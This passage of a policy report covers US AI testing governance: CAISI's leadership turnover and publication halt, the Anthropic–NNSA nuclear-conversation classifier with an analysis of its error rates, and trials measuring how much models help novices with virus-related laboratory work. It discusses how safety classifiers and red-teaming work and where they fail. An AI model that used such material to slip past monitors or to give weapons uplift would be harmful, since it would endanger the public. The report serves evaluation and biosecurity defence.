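CAISI had two directors in the spring and summer of 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department had decided on someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job.

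The Commerce official did not explain the change of mind. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The administration has not confirmed that this was the reason.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The appointment had always been temporary, a Commerce official said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST less than three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of CAISI, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had not done so as of 8 November.

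These changes probably affect the taskforce more than individual evaluations. CAISI's engineers can run an evaluation without a director, but the taskforce needs CAISI to persuade much larger agencies, such as the NSA, to share people and results. An acting head who also runs NIST has less time and standing to do that.

### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary testing before release. The following week the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The Journal attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", who also said CAISI was still testing models internally.

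They also said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* confirms that the page disappeared and notes that the Commerce Department never explained why.

Unnamed sources are no longer the only evidence of the halt, because members of Congress from both parties have written about it. The first was Ted Budd, a Republican senator. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) announced on 30 June that he had asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, to let CAISI publish again. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued that more research from CAISI would help the American companies that build models and the benchmarks for testing them.

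In August, Khanna made a narrower complaint, asking why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). Earlier that month, five Democratic senators had asked how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, requesting an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

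Several of these questions went to officials outside the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. Budd wrote to the White House and only copied in Lutnick. Jim Banks, another Republican senator, sent his questions about unreleased models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Both men seem to have thought the decisions lay outside Commerce.

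NIST continued some of its public work on testing. On 27 July it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Using test data that developers have not seen can make scores more trustworthy, since nobody can train a model on the answers. But the public won't learn from a grade for general performance whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

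Outsiders have also failed to get documents about the new testing framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents.

### Closer to the White House

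By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed this news from The Information, which cited a White House official. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

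In the same report, a senior Commerce official claimed that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, in about April. If that is right, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI when he told it to stop publishing, and the halt would look more like a decision by one of CAISI's own managers than an intervention by a rival office.

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. The two reports are consistent but describe slightly different arrangements. A formal move would give three officials new superiors whom Congress can question, whereas an informal arrangement would leave Commerce officially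 responsible for work that somebody else directs.

Another sign of CAISI's position came in July, when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. CAISI tests how well models find such vulnerabilities, but according to a report summarised in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, officials did not name it among the agencies developing the clearinghouse.

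### Who should control the tests

People who want a civilian agency in charge point first to CAISI's ability, as a civilian body, to share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this would probably end if security agencies took over. Published methods let outsiders catch mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of a test for an AI agent that books flights. The test may check only whether the final booking is correct, and so miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If the test were secret, this fault could go unnoticed for years.

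Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, added that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

CAISI also needs the trust of developers, who can refuse to take part. OpenAI has asked for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called it "the right institutional home" for this work. That support may help CAISI, since companies may give worse access to a tester they distrust. But companies may also like CAISI because it is small and cannot block a release, so their approval doesn't show that its tests are demanding. The Next Web describes CAISI as reliant on the goodwill of the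 companies it scrutinises.

Fewer people have publicly defended moving the work towards the White House and the security agencies. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could also bring more prominence and perhaps more money. According to the Wall Street Journal, Cairncross and Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluations.

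There are also arguments for involving security agencies and keeping some test results secret. A civilian evaluator may show that a model finds flaws in industrial software, but the NSA is more likely to know whether a hostile state is looking for the same flaws. A detailed public report could teach attackers how to use a model more effectively. And if a company plans to release a dangerous model next week, whoever has to decide what to do needs the test results immediately, including the secret ones.

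David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models no matter who was in charge.

Most of what the security agencies need doesn't require civilian testers to give up their independence. Under the 2024 memorandum, the NSA and the Energy Department would do the classified work, while CAISI dealt with developers and led the unclassified tests. It is harder to decide who may block a report or overrule a finding. Putting the testers under White House officials would speed up decisions, but those officials are also responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI. If a leading American model produced a worrying result, they would have a motive to play it down, and the public would have no way to check whether they had.

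Staying in the Commerce Department did not protect CAISI either. The White House reportedly removed its director and stopped its publications while it was still formally part of NIST. Its independence would need firmer protection than its place in a particular department, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish unclassified summaries after a delay. Both would require an act of Congress. The five Democratic senators asked for a statutory framework in August but did not specify these protections.

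Congress would also have to decide how much to spend. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a dispute over another part of the draft, which would override state AI laws, had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. In late June, lawmakers tried to amend a separate bill to add about $100 million. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that a procedural rule stopped the amendments before they could be formally introduced.

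## Nuclear weapons: testing for knowledge that the developer may not hold

Anthropic's engineers can test whether a software flaw reported by Claude, the company's AI model, is real. But they can't check Claude's explanation of how part of a nuclear weapon works, because the facts they would need are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, has experts who can judge the explanation but may not be free to tell Anthropic what makes it dangerous. Anthropic and the NNSA began working on this problem in April 2024, seven months before the Energy Department joined the TRAINS Taskforce.

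### Why the experts can't simply explain

Marking an answer right or wrong can reveal a secret. Suppose a model gives five different answers to the same question, and an official tells the company that the fourth is dangerous and the others are nonsense. The company can now tell which answer is probably correct, and so can anyone who steals the test results. The official could say only that one answer in five was a concern, but that would be much less useful to an engineer who has to stop the model from giving the dangerous answer.

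The law adds another difficulty. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a student with no access to government files. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers call this nuclear information "born secret", and the Act calls it restricted data. It is a crime to communicate or receive restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so.

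The government has used this law against people who worked only from open sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979 it sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article about the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from interviews and public material. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger came from combining concepts that nobody had published together. The judge granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

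Zhang and Henderson think a court could reason the same way about a model that assembles public facts into a weapon design. It might also treat a developer's own warnings about nuclear risks as proof that the developer had reason to expect harm. They are extrapolating from a ruling that does not bind other courts, but a developer still has both legal and technical reasons to involve the government before it asks its model the most dangerous questions.

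### From secret tests to a list that Anthropic could use

NNSA red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company did not disclose the findings, including whether either model gave a dangerous answer.

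After about a year of these tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators to help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic described the list in August 2025 but did not publish it. NNSA had written it at a classification level that the company's staff could read.

An indicator can describe a worrying question without giving the answer, just as a bank can tell its guards to watch for people who ask about the vault's hinges without explaining how to open the vault. But a thief who overheard the instruction would learn that the hinges matter. A list of indicators could reveal similar clues, which is a good reason to keep it private.

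Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. The classifier is a safeguard, and its scores measure how well it recognises dangerous questions rather than how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, which the secret tests examined.

### How well the classifier worked

Anthropic needed realistic prompts to test the classifier, but it had to protect its users' privacy and NNSA had to protect its secrets. NNSA therefore supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked that the results matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the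 process.

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but these figures imply that about 73% were harmful. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 73%. A set of 300 would therefore contain about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

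Zero false alarms in 81 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag none of 81 about 44% of the time (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44), and one that wrongly flags 3.6% would still flag none about 5% of the time.

The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier works. Anthropic did not say whether it held back some prompts for a final test, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it used the artificial prompts for both training and testing. If the final test reused training prompts, the classifier would probably do worse on unfamiliar questions. Anthropic called the testing preliminary and described the artificial prompts as clearer than real conversations.

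Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons, which were in the news because of events in the Middle East. In a further step, an AI system reviewed several flagged conversations together and, with that extra context, correctly classified these as harmless.

The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This shows that it can work outside the original test, but the red-teamers wrote deliberately worrying prompts, whereas a real attacker might disguise the question. Anthropic gave no figures for real traffic, and it could not have given a reliable detection rate without counting the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

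### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but almost no prompts are in ordinary use. As an invented example, suppose people have 10 million conversations about nuclear subjects with a chatbot in a year, and 100 of these are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The base rate, the share of these conversations that are dangerous, is one in 100,000. A classifier that detects 94.8% of the dangerous conversations will find about 95 of them. The number of harmless conversations it flags depends on its false-alarm rate.

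| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 360,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. A large company could afford that, but its staff would be reading 100,000 innocent people's conversations, and a reviewer who sees a thousand harmless conversations for every real threat may stop paying attention. If the company blocked every flagged conversation automatically, it would refuse 100,000 students, engineers and journalists to stop 95 people.

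A second check makes the false alarms easier to manage. In its work on other classifiers, Anthropic describes a first stage that uses little compute and screens everything, followed by a more accurate second stage that checks only what the first one flags. Suppose the second stage dismisses 99% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 95% of the real cases. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real cases, so about one flag in 12 is real, but the company misses 10 dangerous conversations instead of five. These figures assume that the second stage doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

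To show with reasonable confidence that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, a company would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. NNSA's experts can't check that many prompts by hand, but real traffic could supply them. Because almost all real conversations are harmless, the share that the classifier flags is very close to its false-alarm rate. Anthropic could publish that share without revealing any of the indicators.

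### What happened after August 2025

Anthropic offered the method to other developers and planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No other developer seems to have announced a classifier built with NNSA's indicators, though one could be using them without saying so.

Anthropic has since published little about the project. In a post about the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science, Anthropic listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the main safety document for models it released that September, has sections on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks but none on nuclear weapons. The public can't tell whether the classifier is still running or whether any nuclear results are being kept secret.

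According to Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme*, which cites the BBC, the company also advertised in March 2026 for an in-house specialist in chemical weapons or explosives who knew about dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Such a hire may help with dangers about which much of the knowledge is public, but a former nuclear weapons designer would still have to keep restricted data from colleagues.

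By then the partnership was in doubt. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump responded by ordering agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. The department does not seem to have announced the result.

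In September, Lutnick suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but the Pentagon said its "supply-chain risk" label for the company still applied (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). Anthropic lost its legal fight against the label later that month (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

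NNSA's help was voluntary and could end for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as the dispute. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but would find it much harder to know whether the indicators still covered the right questions as its models improved.

NNSA may now be better equipped to test new models. In mid-2026 it authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency intends to use the environment for the Genesis Mission and has not said that it will test commercial models there. Its head, Brandon Williams, said the government could no longer set the pace in AI and could not keep up if purchases took five to seven years.

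The method also doesn't work for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can screen conversations on its own servers, but anyone can run a published model without the classifier, and nobody can recall it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that such a model could itself be "born secret" if people can extract restricted data from it. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers a way to get their models tested, since informal contacts work only for a few large companies. States may be unable to do this instead, because the Atomic Energy Act could override their laws on nuclear information.

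### Whether the classifier guards against a real danger

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that there was much to protect. Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025) reports her criticism, which the AI Now Institute summarises as calling the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has no purpose if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

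Phillips and Morland each produced something that the government wanted to suppress, without needing secret documents. A model trained on public text might combine facts as they did, so Khlaaf could be wrong, but their cases don't prove it. NNSA's red-teaming might show whether Claude could do this in 2024 and 2025, but the results are secret.

That secrecy also makes Anthropic's claims hard to check. The company built the classifier, generated the prompts and published the scores, and the only outside check it described came from its partner. Publishing the indicators would help people avoid detection, but a national laboratory that had no part in the project could write its own test, keep the questions secret and publish the score. NNSA could also say whether its red-teaming had found any answer that went beyond public knowledge, unless even that would reveal too much.

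Another objection is that knowledge is not the main barrier to a nuclear weapon, because a group also needs material that governments guard closely. Phillips drew this conclusion from his own design and called for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson also ask whether governments should focus on later steps towards a weapon instead of restricting information.

Even when material is the bigger obstacle, knowledge still matters, but only up to a limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a one in 10,000 chance of obtaining the material and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of building a working weapon. Its overall chance is one in 50,000. If a model raises the 20% to 40%, the overall chance doubles to one in 25,000. But better knowledge can't raise the overall chance more than fivefold, because the 20% can't go above 100%. Better guarding of the material could bring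 the overall chance close to zero, whatever the group learns from a model.

Governments should therefore put the security of nuclear material first, but the classifier still seems worth having if it is cheap to run and raises few false alarms. It would matter most against people who could get the material but have no weapons scientists, because a state with an established weapons programme has less to learn from a chatbot.

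## Biological weapons: measuring how much a model helps a person

Much of the science behind biological weapons is public because doctors and vaccine researchers need it too. Civilian researchers can therefore test models on biology with less of the secrecy that constrained Anthropic and the NNSA. The hard part is measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. The largest public trial in a physical laboratory found no significant difference between novices with AI models and novices with only the internet. But so few people in either group succeeded that the results are consistent with anything from no effect to a doubling of a novice's chances of success.

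### Questions, plans and people

The cheapest test is a set of questions. Evaluators can run it on a new model immediately and compare the score with those of older models and human experts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has question sets on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models first matched its experts in 2024 and had since come to beat them by up to 60%. The experts, who had doctorates or equivalent professional experience, scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, so beating them by 60% in biology would mean scoring about 61%. The baseline is somewhat uncertain, because UK AISI also gives 40–50% as the average for people with biology doctorates.

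A high score shows that a model has information an attacker might want, but not that a novice would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or manage to follow a correct one.

Expert review of plans is closer to real use. A model, or a person using one, writes a plan for an experiment, and specialists judge whether it would work. The steps of a plan depend on each other, so reviewers can catch a mistake that separate questions would miss. In late 2024 UK AISI first saw models produce experimental plans that were judged accurate, and laboratory work has since shown that such plans are feasible. The best models were also up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. But reviewers can overlook an error that would ruin an experiment, and even a perfect plan doesn't give its reader the manual skill to carry it out.

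Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, so that the two groups are alike on average. These trials are slow and expensive, and the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear.

Many trials test only work that people can do on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of these trials, and their results vary widely. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper reports no significant uplift in a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, or in Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. A later trial found uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. In a 2026 study of 57 novices, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The tasks and participants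 differed, so these results don't establish a trend.

UK AISI also found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A minister would need the actual success rates to judge how worried to be, because the ratio would be the same if success rose from 1% to 5% or from 18% to 90%. UK AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but this doesn't show that they did better than people without one.

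### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in an actual laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, about four-fifths of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

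For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks for four hours each weekday, without technical help from staff. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core of that process. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help a novice rather than how much help the public products would allow.

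The researchers registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks, before the work began, so they couldn't pick a more striking one later. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and people with models finished about six days sooner. If models made no difference, a gap in success rates at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant.

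People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to think less highly of them, while people without models became more convinced that not having one was a disadvantage.

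Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, ran the trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which is the AI industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had one representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. An industry body has reason to hope for a reassuring result and a biosecurity funder may have reason to expect an alarming one, so funding from both is better than funding from either alone.

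### Why both readings are fair

"No significant difference" is a fair summary because it describes the measure the researchers chose in advance, on which the group with models did slightly worse.

The result leaves open the possibility that models help, because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete them. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The researchers calculated that, with success this rare, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

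"Possible uplift" is also a fair description of the result. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to estimate the effect on a typical task of this kind. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. The low end would mean that AI made a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed, and the high end that it more than doubled the novice's chance.

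By the same calculation, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. That would count as "very likely" on the US intelligence agencies' scale, although analysts might have low confidence in it. The researchers chose this calculation after the trial and could have chosen others, but the several versions they tried gave broadly similar combined estimates.

### What newer models might change

The trial can't show how much a 2026 model would help. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out why the models had helped so little. In the original analysis of one task, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 then succeeded. This suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main problem.

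In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that many of those people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice, but the 2026 models the team examined no longer made several of the same mistakes.

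This weakens the idea that the need for laboratory skill will stop novices however good the models get. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. But even with better advice, the people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the practical stage, and only another laboratory trial can show how novices do with a newer model.

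Reflection, an AI company, has begun such trials but said in November 2026 that they were at an early stage. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for a planning exercise with 20 participants. The exercise compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, to see whether releasing Beam would add to the danger. The difference was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly affected the averages.

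Reflection's comparison of the two models doesn't support its conclusion that neither gives novices material help. The comparison would show no difference if both models helped equally, and with 20 people it could miss even a large difference.

### From a laboratory task to expected casualties

An official who wanted to use the laboratory result in a risk assessment might multiply an attack's chance of success by the trial's ratio. In the earlier invented example of an attack on a city, that chance is 0.02 per attempt, and the expected casualties are 20 a year.

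| Ratio from the trial | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected casualties a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.0200 | 20 |
| 0.74 (low end) | 0.0148 | 14.8 |
| 1.42 (estimate) | 0.0284 | 28.4 |
| 2.62 (high end) | 0.0524 | 52.4 |

So 20 expected casualties become anything from 14.8 to 52.4, and the official could not say whether the model had made the city less safe. This range is too narrow, because it includes only the statistical uncertainty in the trial and assumes that the rest of the calculation is right.

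The weakest assumption is that a model helps with an attack as much as it helps with one laboratory task, because an attack has many steps and the model may help with all of them or only some. If success depends on three independent steps and the model multiplies the chance of completing each by 1.42, the overall chance rises by a factor of 2.9 and expected casualties rise from 20 to 57. With the ratios at the two ends of the interval, expected casualties would be about 8 and 360. If the model instead helps only with a step that attackers could already do reliably, expected casualties stay close to 20.

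The trial also left out some of the obstacles an attacker would face. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks rather than one project from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. They also caution against treating the results as a worst case, since models and users will improve.

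A trial of novices shows little about how much a model would help skilled attackers. If unskilled attackers have no chance of success without a model, multiplying that chance by 1.42, or even 2.62, still gives zero, although a model might give them a chance they didn't have before. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

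The calculation also keeps the number of attempts and the casualties per attack fixed, although a model could change both. It leaves out safeguards, which may make a public product less helpful than the models in the trial. It also applies a ratio from mid-2025 to whatever model the official is worried about now.

It would be safer to apply the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 only to laboratory steps that resemble the tasks and to attackers who resemble the participants.

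### How agencies came to share the work

US officials described this danger well before the laboratory trial. In April 2024, two parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and CISA, sent President Biden a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024), the report covered the kinds of AI model that might enable such threats and proposed oversight of how developers train, release and use them. DHS published it that June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024).

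The report's main concern was access to knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes its warning about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct" such attacks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, the report also pointed to limitations in US biological and chemical security rules. Its recommendations included building consensus across agencies and protecting people who report vulnerabilities, according to Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*.

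Agencies kept working on AI testing and biological security after President Trump revoked the order behind the report. Biosecurity is still one of CAISI's priorities, but readers can't tell from the published total of its evaluations how many concerned biology or whether any involved human participants.

Health officials have more influence over the laboratories, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can attach conditions to its research funding. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders will all be accountable for how they assess the rest, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

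The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new British lab focused on defence, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, largely in credits for using their models. UK AISI, which tests those companies' models, will get a further £120 million of public money, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Keeping the two bodies separate seems wise, because the lab will depend on companies whose products UK AISI has to judge.

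### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. If those companies check each order and the customer who placed it, they can stop some dangerous projects regardless of what advice a model has given. These checks complement safeguards such as the nuclear classifier, which can't protect a model once its developer has published the weights.

The US health department first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how screening the synthesis of nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) became a condition of federal research funding under President Biden's AI order. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the details in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which explicitly presented screening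 as a way to manage the risks of AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. People who receive federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the policy divides the work:

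- NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of worrying sequences and red-teams the screening systems and suppliers.
- Suppliers verify their customers, screen orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Federal authorities such as the FBI receive reports of flagged orders.
- Research funders can cut off money for violations, for up to five years.

The red-teaming is the biggest improvement, because the government previously relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. It also lets testers count how many worrying orders a supplier catches, a kind of measurement that is missing for AI. Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify worrying sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

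In the invented example, if screening stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, expected casualties at the high end of the interval would fall from 52.4 to 26.2. Screening would have this effect even if nobody knew how much the model had helped. The benefit would be smaller if attackers could find a supplier that didn't screen, the same threat shifting that complicates other defences.

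The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is harder to dismiss than that of the AI companies, which would gain from a mandate that puts some of the burden of preventing misuse on another industry. NTI says that responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip the checks. Both chambers have bipartisan bills on the subject.

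Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep their access to the American market. The paper also notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

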